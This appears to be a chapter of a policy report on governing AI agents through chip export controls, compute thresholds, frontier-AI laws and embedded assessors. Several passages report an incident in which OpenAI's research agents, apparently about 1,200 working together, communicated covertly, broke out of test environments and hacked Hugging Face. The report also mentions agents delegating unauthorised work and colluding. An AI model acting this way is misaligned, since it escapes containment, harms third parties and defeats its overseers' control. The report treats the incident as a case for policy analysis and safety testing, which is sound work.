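An operator who runs teams of agents one after another on four chips still has to buy or rent those chips. Some researchers and governments therefore want controls on chips, which even unregistered agents need. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so this approach has an enforcement record, which agent registries mostly lack.

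### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is a better target for regulation than the other inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Their reasons are that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a few companies control its supply.

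A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, but nobody can do that with a published algorithm or a downloaded model, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed and memory, while they have no good way to measure talent. The supply chain has only a few companies, so a buyer they refuse has few other places to go.

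The argument for using chips as a point of control is stronger for training models than for running agents. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that one copy of a model needs little compute, which makes it extremely hard to find the computers it runs on. They treat this as a reason to regulate how developers make models, because rules on deployment alone would miss some copies. Satellite images of a data centre also don't show which models run inside it.

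### From lithography machines to finished chips

An AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. A fabrication company uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and supply data quickly enough to keep them running. A company such as Nvidia designs the whole chip and sells it.

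The table combines supplier shares from Sastry and colleagues with 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing supply. Epoch converts chips of different speeds into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent matches the rated speed of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Evidence of concentration | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
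| Lithography for the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | US controls restrict sales; Chinese versions are unlikely until after 2030 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of contract production at 10 nanometres or finer in 2020; Samsung had the rest | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | Huawei's leading chip of 2025 still used their memory | Usable supply is about 1/73 of Nvidia's |
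| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents |

The figure for TSMC's share of fabrication is old, but the company still has its technical lead. Nvidia's position has changed more. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common AI chips, above 90%, but Google's TPU chips are now a serious alternative. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of what Nvidia ships in an average quarter. A rule that covered only Nvidia would therefore miss a large part of the supply, while ASML and TSMC remain much harder to replace.

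### American rules at the end of 2026

US policy on AI chip exports to China has moved back and forth. The Commerce Department tightened its controls in October 2023, and in April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited H20 imports. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China.

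A January 2026 rule put this into effect, with officials deciding case by case. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Far fewer may arrive. The trade site Forkast judges that conditions such as independent laboratory reviews and shipment caps have made the Chinese market unworkable for Nvidia's most advanced hardware.

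Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, usually legally. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know a chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

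"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Wang and colleagues ran ten to twelve small Qwen agents on every four H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. At that ratio, a Chinese company could rent enough chips for about 2,000 agents before the rule applied.

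The duty follows the chip to each new holder, much as the duties in Senator Warner's draft would follow a user's authority from one agent to the next. It covers later resales and changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. But it depends on what each seller knows, and a seller three steps from the data centre may know very little.

Congress may soon go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export control bills, which Congress was on track to pass within days. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Only Congress could repeal such a law, whereas an administration can rewrite its own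 rules, as the past two years have shown.

### Chips that reached China anyway

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers containing restricted AI technology to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In December they charged another man and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes an alleged trick in which replica servers passed US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. No court has yet ruled on these allegations,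 and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Chips also pass through chains of companies. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This explanation serves Nvidia's interests, but it fits the alleged use of front companies.

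Researchers have tried to measure the whole trade in AI chips smuggled to China in several ways. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined indictments and news reports with evidence about dealers in China. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Malaysian and Chinese trade figures for servers going from Malaysia to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that it could find by name in trade and procurement records.

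| Source | What it counted | Period | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips reported as diverted or missing | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Estimated total smuggled | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| CNAS | Estimated total smuggled | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Epoch AI | Server imports that China recorded from Malaysia, minus the exports Malaysia recorded | 2024–25 | $3.2 billion |
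| C4ADS | Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023–25 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million |
| C4ADS | Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | July 2025 – January 2026 | 56 chips worth $1.7 million |

The largest figures depend on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 300,000 reported H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if they were 80% of all those smuggled, and 3 million if they were 10%. Epoch's range is narrower because it discounts doubtful allegations and uses evidence from dealers, though that evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with a claimed stock equal to about 100,000 H100s, but described the data as patchy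 and probably unreliable.

The 300,000 figure may be too high. About 141,000 come from the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors valued the servers at $2.5 billion but identified only $510 million worth as having reached China. Another 111,000 or so come from Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treated the two cases as separate in April, but if the link alleged in December is real, some chips may have been counted twice.

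Because chips can be counted, someone could compare Megaspeed's imports with the machines on site and find that 50,000 processors were missing, which nobody could do for copies of a model. The count didn't show where the processors had gone.

By Epoch's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even so, only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies without any controls, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. But they do seem to have limited China's supply, despite large-scale smuggling.

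### Checking a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill as drafted allows verification through inspections, company statements or "ping-based" signals from the chip. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, replicas can defeat an inspection. Company statements are also weak evidence, as the FCC learned when phone carriers filed screenshots instead of plans to stop robocalls.

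In principle, a trusted server in a known place could ping a chip by sending it a random number. The chip would sign the number with a secret key stored inside it by the manufacturer, and send it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. For a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

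A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The main risk of a chip appearing closer than it is comes from someone extracting its key and using it in another machine near the server. A replica without the key would fail. A slow network can also make an honest owner's chip in Singapore seem much farther away than it is. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all, so officials know that something may be wrong but not where the chip is.

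It is less clear how well this would work across millions of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and the public evidence consists mostly of such statements rather than results from a large trial. Having independent engineers try to defeat the controls on a few thousand exported chips would provide better evidence.

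Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip would pass the check, but the November rule may still forbid the rental. Enforcing that rule requires knowing who the customer is, which is a job for the companies that rent out computers.

### What chip rules can do about agents

Chip controls are best suited to limiting who can train frontier models. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips connected by fast networks, so a few hundred smuggled chips are little help. One dealer in China told a reporter that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The largest alleged diversions involve tens of thousands of chips, so the controls aren't a complete barrier, but they raise the cost and the risk of getting caught. Legal compute thresholds also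 rely on the size of these training runs.

The controls could also limit very large fleets of agents, though the limit would have to be strict. Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could run between 1.6 and 2 million small Qwen agents at once, if each chip could serve as many as one of Wang and colleagues' H200s. Limits written in operations per second also loosen over time. Epoch found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same rated speed could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

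Rules on new sales don't cover chips that people already own. Officials might add a location check to some older chips through a software update, but owners who want to avoid the check have a strong reason to refuse the update. Sales rules also don't restrict legitimate owners whose agents cause trouble. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, the sort of American company that export controls are meant to favour.

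Above all, chip use doesn't show whether an agent is helpful or harmful. The Lisbon trip's 2 × 10¹⁷ operations would take one H100 about 100 seconds at its full rated speed, and a scam of the same length would take the same time and electricity. Chip rules could make the most capable models scarcer and so indirectly limit what some agents can do, but they can't replace a bank's decision to refuse a suspicious payment.

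### Power over who gets chips

Control over who can buy advanced chips brings great influence over who can build advanced AI, and one government currently holds much of that control. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of regulating compute, and the November rule illustrates this risk. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence that an American competitor in Brazil may avoid.

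The rule also took effect on the day it was published, followed by 60 days for public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Urgency may justify the immediate start, since advance notice would have given smugglers time to stock up, but affected companies abroad had little say.

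Private power is also concentrated. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Defenders of chip rules can fairly reply that these companies became dominant by spending huge sums, and that a rule limited to very large clusters would apply mostly to them. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of compute, reviewing controls periodically and giving people legal safeguards. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no government or company could decide alone.

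These safeguards address the objection better for some controls than for others. Counting chips and reporting large clusters give officials information, which courts and legislatures can limit. A remote switch that disables chips in another country gives officials direct power over foreign companies and hospitals, and a government could be tempted to use it in a trade dispute. American courts might offer a foreign owner little protection. A location check that can't disable the chip seems much easier to defend.

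### The push to build rival chips

Restrictions on American chips also give Chinese manufacturers more customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, and attributes the change to the H20 controls. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip industry by 2028. If they succeed, the restrictions will have caused the United States to lose its chokepoint.

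Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But half of them use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about 510,000 more depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. China's own HBM is enough for only about 240,000. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's total output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese HBM, it could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a similar estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

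China also seems determined to build its own chip industry regardless of US policy. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had lifted its ban, which is hard to explain if American controls were the only reason to buy Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress argues for tighter enforcement on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for which China still depends on foreign suppliers. This is a strong reply when the concern is the race to train the largest models.

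That reply is weaker for agents, because an operator doesn't need to match Nvidia's output to run a dangerous fleet. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for this year alone exceed Epoch's central estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025. Chinese chips also compare better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them. How fast a model generates text often depends on how fast memory can deliver data. Huawei's Ascend 950DT may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 if it sells for about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, but the B300 offers more than three times as much raw arithmetic per dollar.

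### Costs for ordinary buyers

Licences, tracking and inspections cost money, and honest customers pay part of the bill. A university in Thailand might lose a research grant while waiting months for a licence. Location checks could mark a working chip as missing because of a bad connection. Sastry and colleagues warn that closer monitoring of computing could expose personal data and trade secrets.

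Most people would never deal with these rules directly, because they use models through a company's website or app and don't own chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Excluding small amounts of compute, as Sastry and colleagues propose, would also protect most researchers and startups. Prices could even fall for buyers in favoured countries. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so Nvidia may sell these buyers some of the chips it can't sell to China.

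The loss of privacy depends on what officials ask for. A signed reply from a chip in Singapore reveals roughly where the chip is, but nothing about the traveller whose hotel search it is running. A record of every job on that chip would reveal much more and raise the same privacy concerns as detailed logs of what agents do.

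## Rules that target frontier training

Chip controls do little to restrain companies that can legally buy all the chips they want. Other laws cover those companies by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess dangers, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements apply to only a few developers, but they could affect every agent that runs on those developers' models, including sub-agents that no registry lists. Most of these laws define which models they cover by the amount of compute used in training.

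### Estimating a model's training compute

Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and the improvement is fairly predictable. A developer can also estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. A compute threshold uses that estimate to pick out models that deserve closer attention. The usual formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about four more, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each parameter.

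For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. The same model would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the state threshold after about 42 trillion.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. Developers also train newer models by having them practise tasks, and the formula leaves out the compute used to generate the practice attempts. A developer can check its own records of chip use, but an outsider often has to guess both N and D.

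### What the laws require above the line

| Law | Models and companies covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force; the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
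| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Similar, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have covered no known model at that time.

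Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as common to the three states' laws. These laws mostly let developers choose their own tests. California, for example, requires developers to explain how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but it doesn't set a test that the model must pass.

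None of the three laws in the table expressly requires a developer to test models acting in groups. The EU's Act comes closest, because its accompanying voluntary code of practice lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. A developer could investigate collusion with a group test or with only a written analysis. In California, a large developer would have to carry out any group tests it promised in its published framework, but it would not have to promise any.

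### Three bills in Congress

A 2023 executive order set a US federal reporting requirement at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. Three bills would now go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
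| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards and tests before internal or external use |
| Stage | Revised version published | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

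Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the earlier FRONTIER Act would have displaced some of them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people involved in AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

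The Hugging Face break-in has influenced this debate. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a September letter, advocacy groups cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and asked the Senate to require independent evaluations both before companies use models internally and before they release them (ARI, 2026).

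OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack, so a licence required only for release, as under the MONITOR Act, might have come too late. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would have come at the right stage, though an evaluator who ran one agent at a time could still have missed what 1,200 agents would do together.

Lawmakers tend to think about one model at a time. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for example, would have required a large developer to assess whether "each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". It counted loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, so the developer would probably have had to report the break-in. But the part on safety frameworks doesn't mention groups of agents. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the largest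 developers would have had to give a licensed outside verifier access to their records at any time. The verifier could have proposed tests of groups of agents in its plan, but would have had no explicit duty to.

Hashim and colleagues don't mention a test of agents as a group in any of the current bills, though their comparison is short and could easily have omitted one. Regulators could add group tests later under the SAFE AI Act's safety standards. Requiring them in the statute would be more dependable, because companies have an obvious reason to argue for testing a single agent, which is cheaper.

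### The same ability for less compute

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be matched with 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The paper's range of five to 14 months per halving gives 17 to 47 months. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate.

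The July FRONTIER Act would have dealt poorly with more efficient training. It required the regulator to review the threshold at least every two years and take account of efficiency gains, but allowed the regulator only to raise it. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of eight over two years. A regulator could reasonably raise a threshold if abilities that once seemed dangerous turned out to be harmless. But if it discovered a dangerous model below the threshold, it would have needed Congress to lower it.

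Developers can also save compute by building on models they already have. Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and then uses another 15% for fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples. The total is 1.035 × 10²⁶, just above the American threshold if fine-tuning counts and below it if it doesn't. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The July FRONTIER Act went further by counting all of the developer's later training.

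Another technique, model expansion, adds parameters to a trained model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it reduces training compute by 20% to 76%, so a model that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP might take as little as 2.4 × 10²⁵. They caution that most such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A developer can also use more compute each time the model runs, which adds nothing to the training total.

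Agent teams make the problem worse. The small agents that matched GPT-5.6 Sol on some of Wang and colleagues' tasks ran on a model with 27 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would have to be trained on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and about 617 trillion to reach the American one. A per-model training threshold therefore misses some abilities that appear only when an operator runs many copies. Adding up the compute used by all the copies wouldn't help, because most large fleets do ordinary work.

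### Learning from another company's model

Distillation can save still more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold saving when a developer reuses an existing model in this way. A model whose own training used 10²⁵ FLOP might then deserve the same attention as one that used 10²⁶.

The saving depends on already having a good teacher, the model whose outputs the new one learns from. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Given enough compute and data, ordinary training did at least as well. When someone had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was the better use of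 the total compute. A stronger teacher could produce a worse student if the student couldn't learn to imitate it.

These models were small, and the students had access to the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A company that distils a rival's model through an API usually gets much less, often just the text. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the savings exist than of how large they would be for a company copying a frontier model from outside.

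In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both the official and people close to the developers have a reason to favor their own account.

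Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A law could count part of the teacher model's compute towards the student's total, but a regulator would have to know which model was the teacher. A developer that had broken another company's terms would be unlikely to disclose this. The teacher's supplier is better placed than the regulator to detect the copying, because large-scale distillation requires an enormous number of requests to the teacher.

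### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December, a month after Moonshot released the model's files. Rules on closed frontier models can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability, but perhaps only briefly.

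Even a delay of a few months could help if companies used it to fix the software flaws that a new model had learned to exploit, though it would do little about scam emails. The lag also varies by task, which a single figure doesn't show, and an operator with a narrow purpose only needs a model that is good at the relevant task.

Regulators' last good opportunity to control an open-weight model through its developer is before release, when the developer can still test the model, remove dangerous material from its training data or decide not to publish the files. After release, other people can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall their copies. An emergency order like those in the three bills would be much more effective against a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

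American law also has limited power over developers in China. The July FRONTIER Act covered models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a Chinese model that Americans download. But the US would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American offices or customers. The EU has the same difficulty with a developer that has no business in Europe, although it can act against European companies that offer the model to others.

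### The argument over thresholds

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) objects to this approach. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her as saying that many changes "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training FLOP, so thresholds don't capture them. Ansari summarises her as claiming that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Another scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos cite adds that a threshold encourages developers to stay just below it without making their models safer.

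Pistillo and Villalobos accept that compute is an imprecise measure but think its loopholes can be closed. They would add the compute saved by techniques such as distillation to a model's total, and use that total only to decide which models to examine. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful first screen that can't govern a model after training. Few defenders of thresholds want to treat a model as dangerous merely because it used a lot of compute, so they are closer to the critics than they first appear.

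The main disagreement is over how much it matters that thresholds miss some models. Testing a harmless model unnecessarily costs a large developer little compared with training it, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no test at all. For risks that only the strongest models pose, thresholds still seem worth having, because they are easy to check and warn regulators before training finishes, which no test of a finished model can do. Thresholds are a poor filter for fraud, where the advantage often comes from running an ordinary model thousands of times.

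In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, he questioned in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but imposes lighter duties. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's choices in applying the law to influence AI regulation elsewhere (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

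### Rules on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes placing duties on the companies that do frontier research, not on each model that crosses a threshold. A company then couldn't escape the duties by training several models just under the threshold, or by distilling a large internal model into a smaller public one. The duties could also cover the company's security, internal agents and handling of warnings. OpenAI failed in areas like these before the Hugging Face attack. Its staff had noticed agents communicating weeks earlier, but testing continued.

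The July FRONTIER Act combined the two approaches. It first required a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, then divided developers by size:

| Category | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

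A developer had to pass both financial tests to enter a higher category. A startup that spent $3 billion on training but had earned only $40 million would not have had to publish a safety framework, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Spending alone would be a better test of who can do frontier research, since revenue often comes years later.

Rules on companies may also miss a small team that distils a strong model cheaply, or a company that runs large fleets of agents on other developers' models, because either may stay below the spending threshold. The company running agents may cause harm by connecting them badly, even if it has never trained a model. Covering it would require a separate rule on operators, and regulators would again face much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as an agent.

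### Limits on a model's agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) instead proposes measuring a model's agency separately from its intelligence. It divides agency into three parts: how rigidly a model holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking a person, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. A regulator could set lower limits for agents in hospitals or power stations than for research assistants, or set a ceiling that no developer may exceed. Insurers could also charge more for agents that scored higher.

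Their method uses the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers would train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in those numbers associated with, say, persistence. They could then change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of that pattern:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the direction associated with persistence, and α sets the strength of the change. Software would adjust α until a second probe gave the desired reading on a scale from −1 to 1. This design is attractive because a probe might be harder for a model to deceive than a test of its answers.

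The idea resembles earlier work in which probes read and changed what a chatbot had inferred about a user's age and education. Nobody has shown that it works for agency, and Boddy and Joseph say it still needs testing on different tasks and kinds of agent. Persistence may not be a single pattern, and a model that keeps searching for a cheaper hotel could look very similar internally to one that keeps attacking a locked server.

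Delegation chains create a further problem because agency doesn't come only from the model. A harness that restarts the model each time it gives up can make the agent persistent even though the model isn't. Ten agents that each stop after one attempt can also pass a task along until one succeeds. A limit on a model's agency would therefore also require testing the software around it. Operators of open-weight models could remove the adjustment that limits agency.

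The goal is still attractive. In July, a reliable way to reduce the persistence OpenAI had trained into its research model, while keeping agents useful, could have helped more than a register of agents' names.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Independent assessors could see how models behave in groups before the public does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a specific part of OpenAI's work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

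This is much more access than the outside investigators had after the Hugging Face attack. Assessors present during testing might question an unexplained message board before it leads to an incident. They can also ask to see how the safeguards work in practice, which is hard to see from a published framework. But a handful of people can't read the output of tens of thousands of agents, so they will have to rely on monitoring software and on staff who tell them where to look.

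Companies can choose not to renew these voluntary arrangements. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors at every such company. The White House's SI Force has also set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor who visits once a year would see far less than one who works on site, so the value of that requirement depends on how much access auditors get.

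Under the SAFE AI Act, the resident evaluators would work for the government. They would have less reason to please the company than assessors who depend on its cooperation, but the government would have to hire people with rare and expensive skills. Neither arrangement allows assessors to follow an agent after a customer connects it to other companies' agents. Assessors could recommend limits before release, but customers' software might undo those limits.

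### Duties for developers whose agents delegate

The most direct rule would require testing groups of agents before release. Researchers and developers already run such tests voluntarily, including the experiment with 1,024 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol. A useful safety test would copy the conditions that led to trouble in July, such as tasks that agents can't solve and a place where they can leave messages. Testers could check whether agents give each other unauthorised work and whether they tell a person.

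No developer can test every group of models. Ten popular models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone varies the tools, instructions or number of copies. Starting with copies of one model seems sensible, because today's chains mostly run inside one operator's system. The developer could then add a few widely used models from other companies. A regulator might require a minimum set of these tests and let assessors propose more.

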